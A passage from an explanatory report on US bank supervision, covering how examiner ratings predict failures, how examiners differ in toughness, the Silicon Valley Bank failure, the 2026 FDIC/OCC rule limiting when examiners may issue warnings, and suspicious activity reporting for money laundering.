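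However, the accounts predict failure so well partly because examiners correct them. In the last year before failure, a bank had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity (its assets minus its debts) downwards in the quarter after an examination, and a 3% chance of revising it upwards. Over the five years before failure, the average bank's equity fell by about nine percentage points as a share of its assets, and revisions to earlier accounts made up about four of those points. If examiners stopped checking, the accounts would probably predict failure less well, so a regulator could not replace the examiners with a formula and expect the same results.

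The study's conclusions have changed in a way that fits this reading. In its October 2025 abstract, Correia and colleagues wrote that supervisors anticipate most failures with a high degree of accuracy. In a revised abstract, they instead write that failures typically follow closure decisions based on hard information about equity, information that supervision partly produces. In slides for a 2026 conference, they call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

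Most of the failures involved small banks with bad loans, which examiners can find by reading loan files. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) review longer historical evidence in *Bank Failures* and likewise report that examiners who investigated failed banks mainly blamed poor assets and insolvency. The ratings may be less accurate for large banks or for other dangers, such as the losses from rising interest rates that preceded Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023.

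### Most sanctioned banks survive

Regulators can also impose public sanctions, which range from written agreements to orders to stop a harmful practice. At least 80% of the banks that failed had received one from a federal agency at some point since 2000, compared with about 35% of the banks that survived. Most sanctioned banks still survived, because survivors far outnumbered failures. With 550 failures among 10,000 banks, these percentages mean that about 440 failing banks and 3,300 surviving ones received sanctions, so about 12% of sanctioned banks failed.

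Some of the other 88% may have survived because of the sanction, so they were not necessarily false alarms. If sanctions saved one in ten of these survivors, about 330 more of the threats were real, and precision rises from 12% to 21%. As with averted crises, nobody knows the true number.

Regulators also sanction banks for breaking laws and rules, which may have nothing to do with the risk of failure. The count covers 24 years, so it also includes sanctions that were imposed long before a bank failed and did not predict the failure.

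The most drastic sanction, prompt corrective action, requires a bank to raise new capital and limits what it can do in the meantime. Only about a quarter of failing banks received it, and almost no surviving banks did. The law imposes this sanction when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds, but banks often cross the lowest threshold too late for the sanction to be useful. Even in the last quarter before failure, only 58% of failing banks counted as critically undercapitalised.

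Some banks also seem to avoid the threshold by choosing how to report their losses. A bank becomes critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity falls below 2% of assets. Correia and colleagues found that many of the weak banks that later revised their accounts had originally reported figures just above 2% and fell below it after the revision. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of gaming. Examiners can limit it because they can question the reported figure, whereas a purely automatic alert would use it unchecked.

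### The same bank, a different examiner

A rating also depends on who makes it, which the accuracy figures don't reflect. *Noisy Experts* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studies 13,020 examinations from 1998 to early 2020, led by 2,272 examiners. Regulators rotate examiners among the banks in a state, so over time no examiner should get systematically worse banks than a colleague. If one examiner still gives worse ratings than another, the difference must come largely from the examiners.

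For each examination, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the rating from the bank's accounts, the state and the date, and calculated how far the actual rating differed from the prediction. They classed examiners who usually gave worse ratings than predicted as tough. They found no sign that tough examiners had been assigned weaker banks, either in the accounts at the time or in how the banks' existing loans performed afterwards.

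Toughness varied between examiners with a standard deviation of about 0.135 rating points, after correction for the small number of examinations per person, compared with 0.48 for one bank's ratings over time. In simulations based on all departures from the predicted ratings, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner, and a 5% chance of getting a 1. If the chances are independent, about 35% of such banks would cross the threshold of 3 at least once in ten examinations for this reason.

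The 4.2% measures departures from what the average examiner would have done, so it is not quite a false-alarm rate. The average examiner may be wrong, and an examiner who seems tough may have noticed something that is not in the accounts.

Much of the disagreement concerns management, the most subjective of the six components. Management accounts for about half of the overall rating, and tough examiners give it more weight than lenient ones do. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025), a discussion of a later version of the study, notes that when state and federal examiners rated the same bank at the same time, they disagreed in 28% of cases, and in 31% on management.

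Removing the examiner's judgement would also remove useful information. When a rating was worse than the accounts predicted, the bank's bad loans tended to increase over the next quarter, so examiners had noticed real problems. But the examiners whose ratings differed most from the predictions were no better at forecasting than the others. Agarwal and colleagues also recalculated the ratings, giving management a weight of 29% instead of about half. The new ratings were slightly better at predicting changes in bad loans but worse at predicting the bank's next official rating.

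*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the study, reports that machine-learning models beat examiners at narrowly defined forecasts but did not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments. It is hard to say how much this counts against the models, because assessments that vary with the examiner are a doubtful standard.

Repullo doubts that anyone can fully separate useful judgement from noise, because what an examiner learns by talking to managers is an imperfect signal. This is a fair objection to treating every rating that departs from a bank's accounts as an error. It is a weaker objection to comparing examiners, because rotation should give tough and lenient examiners equally good banks on average. Repullo also points out that the evidence against examiners who use the most discretion is only marginally significant.

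*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings that the Federal Reserve gave to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2005 to 2023. A model using earlier ratings, accounts and market data explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. In slides on an earlier version, Beyhaghi and colleagues report that public data alone explained about 70%. The unexplained variation was larger when examiners had better access to private information, for instance because they worked on site or within 50 miles of the company. This suggests that some of the unexplained variation reflects examiners' private knowledge of the company.

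Part of the difference between actual and predicted ratings depends on the examiner. If an examiner had rated other companies one point more harshly than predicted, the next rating was about 0.25 points harsher than predicted, even after allowing for differences between companies. Ratings were also lenient before crises, when warnings would have been most useful, and strict after them, when a bad rating could add to a shortage of credit.

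Tomy criticises the study's method because what the model leaves unexplained includes missing variables and random error as well as the examiner's judgement. Tomy would put public data and measures of private information into a single model instead of using a second model to analyse what the first leaves unexplained. The study also lacks the rotation that *Noisy Experts* relies on, so *Noisy Experts* provides stronger evidence that individual examiners are tough or lenient.

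### What a worse rating does to a bank

Because rotation assigns some banks to tougher examiners almost at random, Agarwal and colleagues could also estimate how a worse rating affects a bank. Within a year, a rating one point worse than the bank would otherwise have received raised its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by 1.8 percentage points and cut its loan growth by 9.7 percentage points. A bank that began the year with $100 million in loans would therefore end it with almost $10 million less in loans than it would have had with the better rating. The effects lasted for two to three years, although the estimates for later years are less precise.

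This is the best available measure of the effect of a false alarm in which an examiner gives a 3 to a bank that deserved a 2. It is much larger than the effect of an ordinary difference between examiners. An examiner one standard deviation (0.135 points) tougher than average would reduce loan growth by about 1.3 percentage points.

Banks also seem to protect themselves in advance. In states where ratings had recently been hard to predict, banks held more capital and expanded their lending more slowly than similar banks elsewhere. Loan growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower in a state with fairly unpredictable ratings than in one with fairly predictable ratings. If the unpredictability caused this difference, false alarms reduce lending even at banks that never receive one. Repullo sees a possible benefit, since the same caution makes banks safer.

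Beyhaghi and colleagues found a similar pattern among holding companies. A year after receiving a rating one point worse than predicted, companies had about 6% fewer assets and somewhat more capital than they would otherwise have had. Bad loans rose after ratings that were better than predicted. These results are harder to interpret, because an examiner may have given a bad rating after learning that the company was in trouble and would have to shrink anyway.

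### Strict and lenient examiners in the 2008 crisis

Researchers can use a second kind of rotation to test strictness during a crisis. The law allows federal and state agencies to take turns examining the same state-chartered bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) treats this schedule as a natural experiment because its timing does not depend on the bank's condition. The paper reports that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State agencies may be more reluctant to give bad ratings because they care more about local jobs and credit. The paper also reports that failures were more common in states with more lenient supervisors, but states differ in other ways too.

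Correia and colleagues applied the idea to the crisis that followed the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Healthy banks that alternated between the two agencies were due for a federal examination in the next 18 months if the state had examined them last, and for a state examination otherwise. Before the crisis, the two groups had similar ratings, size, profits, capital and bad loans. The main sample has about 3,600 state-chartered banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets.

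One early federal examination had lasting effects. Regulators had too few staff to look for trouble everywhere, so they kept giving extra attention to banks that an examiner had already identified as troubled. Between late 2008 and the end of 2013, a bank that was assigned a federal examiner early had an average rating 0.22 points worse than it would otherwise have had. It also recognised more losses and paid smaller dividends.

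Strictness increased a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4% across the whole sample. It also brought failures forward by about 14 months. Tomy notes that such results show the effects of stricter supervision, not whether supervision as a whole works.

When a bank failed under a strict examiner, the FDIC's insurance fund lost less. The saving was about nine percentage points of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 22%. This estimate is based on only 116 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of almost 19 points to no saving. Strict examiners may have closed banks before the banks lost more money, or closed some that were in better condition to begin with.

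The saving also applies only to banks that failed, and strictness at least roughly doubled the number of failures. If the banks were of equal size, the central estimates imply that strict supervision increased the fund's total losses up to the end of 2013. The extra closures would still be worthwhile if those banks were insolvent and would have cost even more later, but a mistake if many could have recovered. The study does not cover the cost after 2013 of banks that lenient examiners left open, so it cannot establish how many of the closures were false alarms.

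### Which lending was lost

By the end of 2013, banks under strict supervision had 5.8% less in outstanding loans than they would otherwise have had. Lending at the average bank grew by 14% over the same period. Business loans fell by 6.5% and loans secured on commercial property by 6.8%. The banks also had about 3% fewer branches and 2% fewer employees.

These figures include only banks that still existed at the end of 2013, because the calculation requires a loan total for both dates. They leave out any lending lost when regulators closed a bank. That loss may have been modest, since other banks bought more than 500 of the 557 banks that failed after 2000, but a buyer does not necessarily keep lending to the same customers.

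By the end of 2018, the estimated difference in lending had shrunk to 0.5% and was no longer statistically significant. Lending may have recovered completely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 5%, so all of the earlier loss could have persisted.

Some of the lost loans were probably not worth making. A weak bank may keep renewing loans to borrowers who cannot repay, to avoid reporting a loss. This practice, called evergreening, ties up money that better businesses could use, so an examiner who stops it reduces lending without harming the economy. But Correia and colleagues think that strictness also cut off credit to some sound borrowers. Business loans fell about as much as property loans, although fewer of them defaulted in the crisis, and closing branches makes it harder for local firms to borrow.

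Evidence from Europe shows more directly which borrowers supervision affects. Altavilla and co-authors (2020) used 15 credit registers, which are databases of individual loans. According to Correia and colleagues' summary of the results, supervision reduced lending to firms with high credit risk but increased it to firms with no overdue loans. If that holds generally, closer monitoring cuts some loans but also improves the mix. However, a firm with high credit risk may still have a good project, and a register of existing loans cannot show what that project would have earned.

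Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts gives more of its supervisors' time to its largest banks, and a bank may be among the largest in one district when a similar bank elsewhere is not. They found that the banks with more attention had safer loans and steadier results, and lost less when their industry did badly, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

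According to a 2016 summary on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the closely supervised banks also had fewer bad loans but set aside similar reserves against losses. A 2020 post on the same blog reports that these benefits were small in normal times and larger in downturns.

Correia and colleagues also summarise three other American studies. Kandrac and Schlusche (2020) used a natural experiment in supervisory attention and found that supervision can reduce both risk-taking and failures. Ivanov and Wang (2024) found that banks cut their credit commitments after a downgrade. Granja and Leuz (2024) found that lending increased after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient regulator of savings banks, and other agencies took over. Lending rose because the stricter supervisors made the banks correct weaknesses in their management and lending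 practices.

The studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Hirtle and colleagues compare banks that got more attention for many years with banks that got less. A bank that gets more attention for years can adjust gradually and choose safer loans without shrinking. A downgrade is sudden, and a bank's quickest response is to lend less.

The effect of strictness also depends on the economy and on the bank's initial condition. In a crisis, recognising losses uses up capital that is hard to replace, so a strict examiner forces a bank to cut back just as other lenders are doing the same. In calmer times, a bank that corrects bad practices can raise capital and expand, which may be how the savings banks came to lend more. A poorly run bank can gain a lot from an examiner's criticism, but a healthy bank that gets a 3 because its examiner is tough has little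 to correct and still faces the restrictions.

Monitoring can benefit a bank's shareholders. According to *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, small US holding companies suffered large losses in market value when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced how much they had to report. The proposed explanation is that shareholders had relied on the regulator to check the accounts and would now have to pay for more checking themselves. The cost of monitoring to a bank, F in the cost rule, therefore depends on what the supervisor does with the information. Checking the accounts may cost the bank less than it saves its owners, but a bank that is mistakenly downgraded loses a good deal of business.

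On the evidence so far, Danielsson and Uthemann are partly right about risk-taking. Supervision reduces it, and strictness in a crisis probably causes some sound borrowers to lose their loans. But extra supervisory attention in ordinary times has made large banks safer without measurably slowing their growth. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim is about monitoring intrusive enough to catch every threat, which would go far beyond anything in these studies. The difference between a federal and a state examiner is small by comparison, and the effects of monitoring could grow much faster than its intrusiveness. Tomy notes that neither of the two rating studies can determine how strict supervision should be.

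Risky lending may also move instead of disappearing. Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared local supervisors, who favoured larger banks, with a central supervisor that treated banks more equally but knew less about them. When supervision of the larger banks tightened, particularly risky lending shifted to smaller ones. Firms that depended on the tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employed fewer people. A regulator that measured only the larger banks would have recorded a fall in risk and missed some of the risk that had moved to less closely supervised banks.

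## Silicon Valley Bank and the 2026 US rule on when examiners may warn a bank

Most of the failures in the studies of examiners' ratings involved small banks with bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank was far larger, and it failed in March 2023 after putting money that depositors could withdraw at any time into bonds that would not mature for years. At the time, it had 31 formal warnings from examiners outstanding, but only one was about the danger from rising interest rates. Regulators and their critics have drawn opposite lessons from this. In 2026 two US regulators adopted a rule that limits when examiners may issue such warnings.

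### What the examiners noticed

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life-science companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. Deposit insurance did not cover most of this money, so depositors had reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. The bank invested much of the money in long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its market value if rates rise to 4%, because buyers can then get more elsewhere. In 2022 rates rose by about 2.5 percentage points, and customers began to draw down their deposits.

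On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together that was about 85% of all deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, and beSpacific, a legal research blog, reports that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

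The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks later. Unlike the examiners, the reviewers knew which weaknesses had turned out to matter. Much of the review concerns matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are formal written warnings that a bank must correct something, and a more urgent version called matters requiring immediate attention. In its chapter on supervision, the Federal Reserve counts 54 such warnings to the company from 2019 on. The 31 still open when the bank failed were about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, which is also the source for most of this table.

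| Danger | What examiners noticed | What they did | Rating for that area (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses if interest rates rose | Weak management of the risk, in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | Gave informal advice, then one MRA in November 2022 | 2 until the failure |
| Sudden withdrawals | Basic shortcomings in planning for them, in November 2021 | Issued six warnings | 1 in May 2021, 2 from August 2022 |
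| Weak management | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Issued three urgent warnings in May 2022 | 2 from 2017 to 2021, worse from August 2022 |

The bank had exceeded its own long-term limits for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with the excess by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have paid out if rates rose. Examiners didn't regard the risk as material until late 2022. Even then their one MRA concerned the reliability of the bank's simulations. They planned to lower the rating for this area from 2 to 3, but the bank failed before they had finished.

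Examiners misjudged the risk of withdrawals because they relied on a common measure that counted most deposits as stable unless they came through brokers or were large fixed-term deposits. The bank's big uninsured accounts therefore looked safe. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a drain on its cash, but examiners accepted the shortfall as an operational matter. The review concludes that the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent warning.

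The examiners were slowest to downgrade the bank's management. They considered a downgrade in November 2021, but officials in Washington let them postpone it while they gathered enough support, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and some doubted that they could reasonably change their minds so soon. The downgrade came in August 2022, the first since 2017. Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement for the bank to correct its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

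### A miss, a slow response or too many warnings?

Examiners largely missed how quickly Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors could withdraw their money. They saw the interest-rate problem three years in a row but judged it too minor for a formal warning, so the result was much the same as if they had missed it. They did issue formal warnings about the bank's management and its planning for withdrawals, but then acted too slowly.

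Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, believes that minor warnings drew attention away from the serious danger. Hill (2025), in *Proposal Regarding Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, notes that most of the 31 open warnings had nothing to do with core financial risks, and that the one on interest rates concerned the bank's modelling "rather than the hole in the balance sheet". A Reuters timeline gives his view some support, since the warnings it lists from December 2022 and January 2023, when the bank was already losing deposits, include ones about cybersecurity and the management of outside suppliers. The Federal Reserve's review also found that the bank's directors often treated warnings as a compliance exercise, which is a plausible effect of receiving so many.

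But examiners issued no serious warning about the bonds before November 2022, so none could have been overlooked among the other warnings before then. The review attributes the delays to a habit of seeking consensus and more evidence, the bank's move to a new supervisory team as it grew, and a less assertive policy on supervision, rather than to the number of warnings.

The number of warnings may itself have been a useful signal. If similar banks had about ten open warnings each, a supervisor who counted them would have picked out Silicon Valley Bank. Some of the intrusion-detection systems described earlier add up weak signals in the same way. But the quality of this signal cannot be judged from one failed bank, and nobody has published how many banks with 30 open warnings survived.

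Other banks' ratings suggest that supervisors' blind spot extended beyond Silicon Valley Bank. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found that supervisors downgraded banks exposed to higher rates only after the Federal Reserve had begun raising them. Banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits were no more likely than others to be downgraded. In the November 2023 version, Gopalan and Granja (2023) described the timing more favorably, writing that downgrades began "as early as the second quarter of 2022".

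They also found that supervisors were more likely to downgrade a bank for losses on bonds it may sell than for losses on bonds it intends to keep until maturity. Banks value the first group at market prices and keep the second on the balance sheet at roughly what they paid, but a bank that has to sell its bonds in a run loses money on both.

Downgraded banks later reduced their exposure to interest rates, so downgrading worked to some extent where supervisors used it. *Discussion*, Nguyen's (2024) commentary on the study, calls the effect partial and adds that only the ratings for liquidity and market risk fell. *US Bank Regulators Could Have Averted $9 Billion in Losses*, a Chicago Booth article on the research, credits regulators with containing some of the danger. It also reports the researchers' view that the failure to catch a fairly simple risk raises questions about a system that costs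 $2 billion a year.

### The two thresholds in the 2026 rule

On 27 August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a joint rule on warnings and sanctions, which took effect on 2 November. The OCC supervises 986 institutions, mostly national banks, and the FDIC supervises about 2,700, mostly smaller banks with state charters. The rule does not apply to the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so it would not have covered that bank.

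The final rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets one threshold for a matter requiring attention (MRA) and a higher one for an "unsafe or unsound practice", a finding that can lead to fines, binding orders or the loss of deposit insurance. Either finding can be based on harm that has already happened. If the harm has not yet happened, the bank's conduct must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence and threaten to materially harm its finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

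| Examiner's response | How probable the harm must be | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | No minimum | Nothing |
| MRA | It "could reasonably be expected" under "current or reasonably foreseeable conditions" | Correct the problem |
| Finding of an unsafe or unsound practice | It is "likely" if the conduct continues | Comply with any order or penalty that follows |

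Suppose a bank has imprudently bought a large amount of long-term bonds. There is a 15% chance that interest rates will rise sharply, and if they do, the bank has a 90% chance of serious losses. Otherwise it is safe. The overall probability of harm is 13.5%, which few people would call likely, so examiners probably could not find an unsafe or unsound practice. But they could issue an MRA, because a sharp rise in rates is foreseeable and they would expect it to cause serious harm. The lower threshold therefore lets examiners warn a bank about an improbable event if they can describe the event and explain why it would hurt the bank.

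The cost rule from the first section uses the overall probability. At 13.5%, it favours a warning if a miss is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm. It also supports two thresholds, because a mistaken order to a bank does more damage than a mistaken request to correct something.

The agencies refused to put a number on either threshold. They considered suggestions such as 10% or 51% for "likely" but decided that a figure would give a false sense of precision. They also set no time limit for the harm to occur and left examiners to judge what is material. This lends some support to Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that nobody can calculate a threshold for every threat. The agencies have instead set one in words for all threats, which stricter and more lenient examiners may interpret differently.

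Materiality also depends on the bank. At larger, more complex or otherwise riskier banks, examiners may act on smaller harms than they could at a small local bank, and may look at single business lines instead of the whole bank.

The requirement that a practice be imprudent could matter most in a boom. If most banks are making the same mistake, each can argue that its conduct is generally accepted. The agencies reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, but an examiner who does so has to criticise much of the industry.

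### What examiners may say below the threshold

Examiners may still use a supervisory observation to tell a bank about a lesser weakness. The bank does not have to correct the weakness, submit a plan or show the observation to its directors, and examiners cannot track whether it acts, beyond their normal examination records. They cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. Something must change at the bank or around it so that the problem meets the MRA standard. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says this gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk.

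The rule treats violations of banking law separately. Its text allows examiners to issue an MRA for any actual violation, but the agencies say they will do so only for substantive violations, meaning those that form a pattern, do more than minimal harm, require more than minimal repayment to customers, or involve misconduct by insiders. Examiners can still order a bank to correct a lesser violation.

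A bank that ignores an observation takes some risk, because examiners may use the facts behind it to justify a worse rating. When the agencies proposed the rule, they suggested that any downgrade to 3 or worse should come with an MRA or an enforcement action, which would have made it harder to lower a rating this way. They left this out of the final rule, partly because regulators had proposed wider changes to the rating system in May 2026.

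The agencies received 36 comments and kept the substance of both thresholds, but they exempted individuals from the new definition of an unsafe practice. Under the proposal, a loan officer at a very large bank might have escaped punishment because no single employee could materially harm the bank, and could then have repeated the misconduct at a smaller one. The final text also defines financial harm, explains how the thresholds vary with a bank's risk, creates the separate category for lesser violations, and requires examiners to base their decisions on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

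### How both sides use the failure

The agencies argue that examiners and bank managers have limited time and should spend it on problems that could make a bank fail. They estimate that OCC-supervised banks will save more than $100 million a year by dealing with fewer MRAs, which can require consultants, new staff and new computer systems. The FDIC adds that criticism from examiners may discourage banks from offering useful services, so fewer warnings might mean more lending, but it has no data to estimate this effect. The studies of strict examiners make the effect plausible, although they looked at worse ratings and tougher examinations rather than individual MRAs.

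The agencies say the new standard would have allowed an MRA about interest rates at Silicon Valley Bank throughout 2022, because a considerable rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable. That is probably right, but the old standards also allowed one, and examiners chose to give informal advice instead. The new standard covers only when examiners may warn a bank, so it would not have made them issue an MRA. A warning would also have been more useful in 2020 or 2021, when the bank could still have sold its bonds without heavy losses, but the agencies do not say whether their standard would have permitted one then.

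In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five Democratic senators asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal. They say examiners found the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not force the bank to fix them, and they conclude that examiners need more power to act early. The record supports their account of the bank's planning for withdrawals. It supports their account of the interest-rate risk less well, because examiners issued no formal warning about that risk until it was almost too late.

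The senators' main objection is that "likely" excludes improbable disasters. American courts have often used a 1966 definition, under which conduct was unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage. The new definition requires the harm to be both probable and material. An examiner could hardly call a bank's destruction likely if a practice had a 5% chance of causing it, yet under the cost rule the examiner should act if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The senators also argue that the change is unlawful, because Congress attached conditions about likelihood to some powers in the same law but not to the phrase being redefined.

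The rule lets examiners issue a formal warning, called a matter requiring attention (MRA), about foreseeable conditions that have not yet arrived, so the claim that it would stop formal warnings until problems have "metastasized" goes too far. But the rule does make permanent the kind of informal response that failed at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners raised interest-rate problems informally in three successive annual examinations. Under the new rule, three observations that the bank ignored would not by themselves justify an MRA.

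Critics who wrote to the agencies also argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports the critics. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blames managers who pursued growth without adequate controls. Still, one failure is weak evidence, since many banks with poor procedures survive. A proper test would compare later losses at banks that received procedural MRAs with losses at similar banks that did not. The agencies cite no such test for their own view either.

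The thresholds also concern harm to the bank itself. The senators give the example of a bank that creates dangerous mortgage securities and sells them all to others. Examiners could not stop it on these grounds, because its own finances might be in little danger. The agencies answer that these powers were never mainly meant to address risks to the whole system, and that safer banks make the system safer. The thresholds still leave out some systemic threats, because systemic crises often involve losses that one firm passes to another.

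The agencies concede that the narrower MRA standard "could delay" the discovery of risks and in extreme cases contribute to a failure, though they think this unlikely. A rough calculation from their estimate of savings shows that even a small increase in the risk of a large failure could outweigh those savings. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund $16.1 billion. If the rule saves banks $100 million a year, one extra failure of that size every 161 years would cancel the savings. If it saves $500 million a year, one every 32 years would. The calculation excludes both the damage a failure does to the rest of the economy and any benefit from extra lending.

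### The Federal Reserve, longer gaps between examinations and the October dispute

The Federal Reserve has moved in the same direction without a binding rule. In a statement of principles released in November 2025, it told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over procedures and documentation. Future Fed leaders could withdraw this guidance quickly, whereas the OCC and the FDIC would normally have to propose a rule change and invite comments. According to slides on the changes in US supervision from Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026), higher thresholds for MRAs may reduce the burden on banks, but research shows that supervision works best when it acts early. Columbia SIPA also warns that regulators will get fewer early warnings if they conduct fewer simultaneous examinations of the same subject at several banks.

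In September 2026 the federal regulators also made more community banks eligible for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). For a bank that moves to the longer schedule, the average wait between the start of a problem and the next examination rises from six months to nine, if problems are equally likely to begin at any time. Regulators still receive the bank's accounts every quarter, but examiners often have to correct a failing bank's accounts.

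Hill defended the new rule on 6 October, arguing that the changes are meant to make banks safer and do not weaken oversight (Berry, 2026, *FDIC's Hill defends supervision and merger reforms*). On 23 October Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, called on regulators to scrap the higher thresholds, saying they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

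Cybersecurity is a hard case for the rule because a failure to install software updates is a weakness in procedure until an attacker exploits it. The agencies say such a weakness can justify an MRA, depending on how severe and how likely the financial harm is and whether other safeguards make up for the weakness. They say other safeguards may not easily offset outdated operating systems and poor updating. But if AI makes attacks easier, past losses will understate how likely the harm is, and an examiner who must argue from objective facts may have mostly evidence from before attacks became easier.

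### Which mistakes supervisors get blamed for

When examiners decide whether to issue a warning, they consider what will happen to them if they are wrong, as well as the wording of the threshold. The law professor Jonathan Macey expects this to produce too many alerts. His *Error and Regulatory Risk in Financial Institution Regulation* (2017) argues that regulators will do anything to avoid treating a systemically important firm as unimportant, because that mistake would have serious professional consequences for them and the opposite mistake would have few.

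This account fits the 54 warnings at Silicon Valley Bank better than it fits the single round of downgrades in more than five years. This may be because warnings and downgrades exposed examiners to different risks. An MRA recorded that they had noticed a problem, and it did little harm if they were wrong. A downgrade was more serious, and regional supervisors usually sought agreement from staff in Washington first. They needed formal approval for enforcement against a bank of that size. Examiners in this position have reason to issue many warnings and escalate few.

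Supervisors also face blame for false alarms and misses at different times. A bank that thinks a warning is unfair complains at once, while a miss may take years to come to light, by which time another examiner may be in charge. Most misses never come to light, because most weak banks survive. So supervisors hear mainly about false alarms in good years and about misses after a failure.

A change in supervisory culture can move a threshold even when nobody changes the rules. According to the senators' letter, Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said in 2018 that changing its supervisory culture would be the least visible and most consequential part of the job. The Federal Reserve's review found that staff later felt they needed more evidence than before, and in some cases took no action as a result. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog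 calls the review's conclusions about this shift its most interesting but also its most nebulous, and nobody has measured how far the threshold moved.

The 2026 rule will probably push in the same direction. Examiners must now justify every MRA with facts and reasoning that the bank can use in an appeal, but they have no similar duty to explain why they did not issue one. This makes false alarms easier to challenge without making misses easier to see, so cautious examiners may issue fewer MRAs than the rule allows. Regulators could test this by checking which observations came before losses and whether the banks had acted on them, though the limits on tracking how banks respond will make that harder.

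## Reports of suspected money laundering

US law requires banks to monitor their customers for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime or moving money for an illegal purpose. A bank that suspects a customer of it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government. The bank's compliance team does the monitoring, and it has more reason to report too much than too little. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer, and the customer cannot complain because the law forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed a SAR. Economists have argued since 2006 that these incentives can produce so many reports that investigators catch fewer launderers.

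### One customer's deposits, from the bank's software to an investigator

A US bank must file a routine currency transaction report for cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. Splitting a larger sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three consecutive days. The bank's software raises an alert because one of its rules flags repeated deposits just below $10,000. The bank chooses such rules and their thresholds itself.

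A human reviewer then looks at the account. If the café takes in about $9,500 on any busy day, the reviewer will probably close the alert. If it usually takes in $3,000, the reviewer may suspect structuring. The bank must file a SAR on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction breaks the rules. It generally has 30 days to file after noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

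The SAR goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury. FinCEN is the country's financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects such reports, and it stores them in a database that 464 agencies can search. An investigator may find the report on the café owner within a week, years later when the name comes up in another case, or not at all.

FinCEN's annual figures begin with the SAR, so the counts for the first two stages must come from banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them in 2018. Most of the later figures in this table come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

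| Stage | Count | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at 19 large banks, 2017 | About 16 million | Reviewers filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts |
| SARs at those banks, 2017 | About 640,000 | A median of 4% led to a follow-up inquiry, at banks that kept track |
| SARs from all US filers, fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database, which also holds other reports |
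| SARs naming subjects of five FBI programmes, fiscal 2025 | About 20,100 | These equal about 0.4% of a year's SARs |

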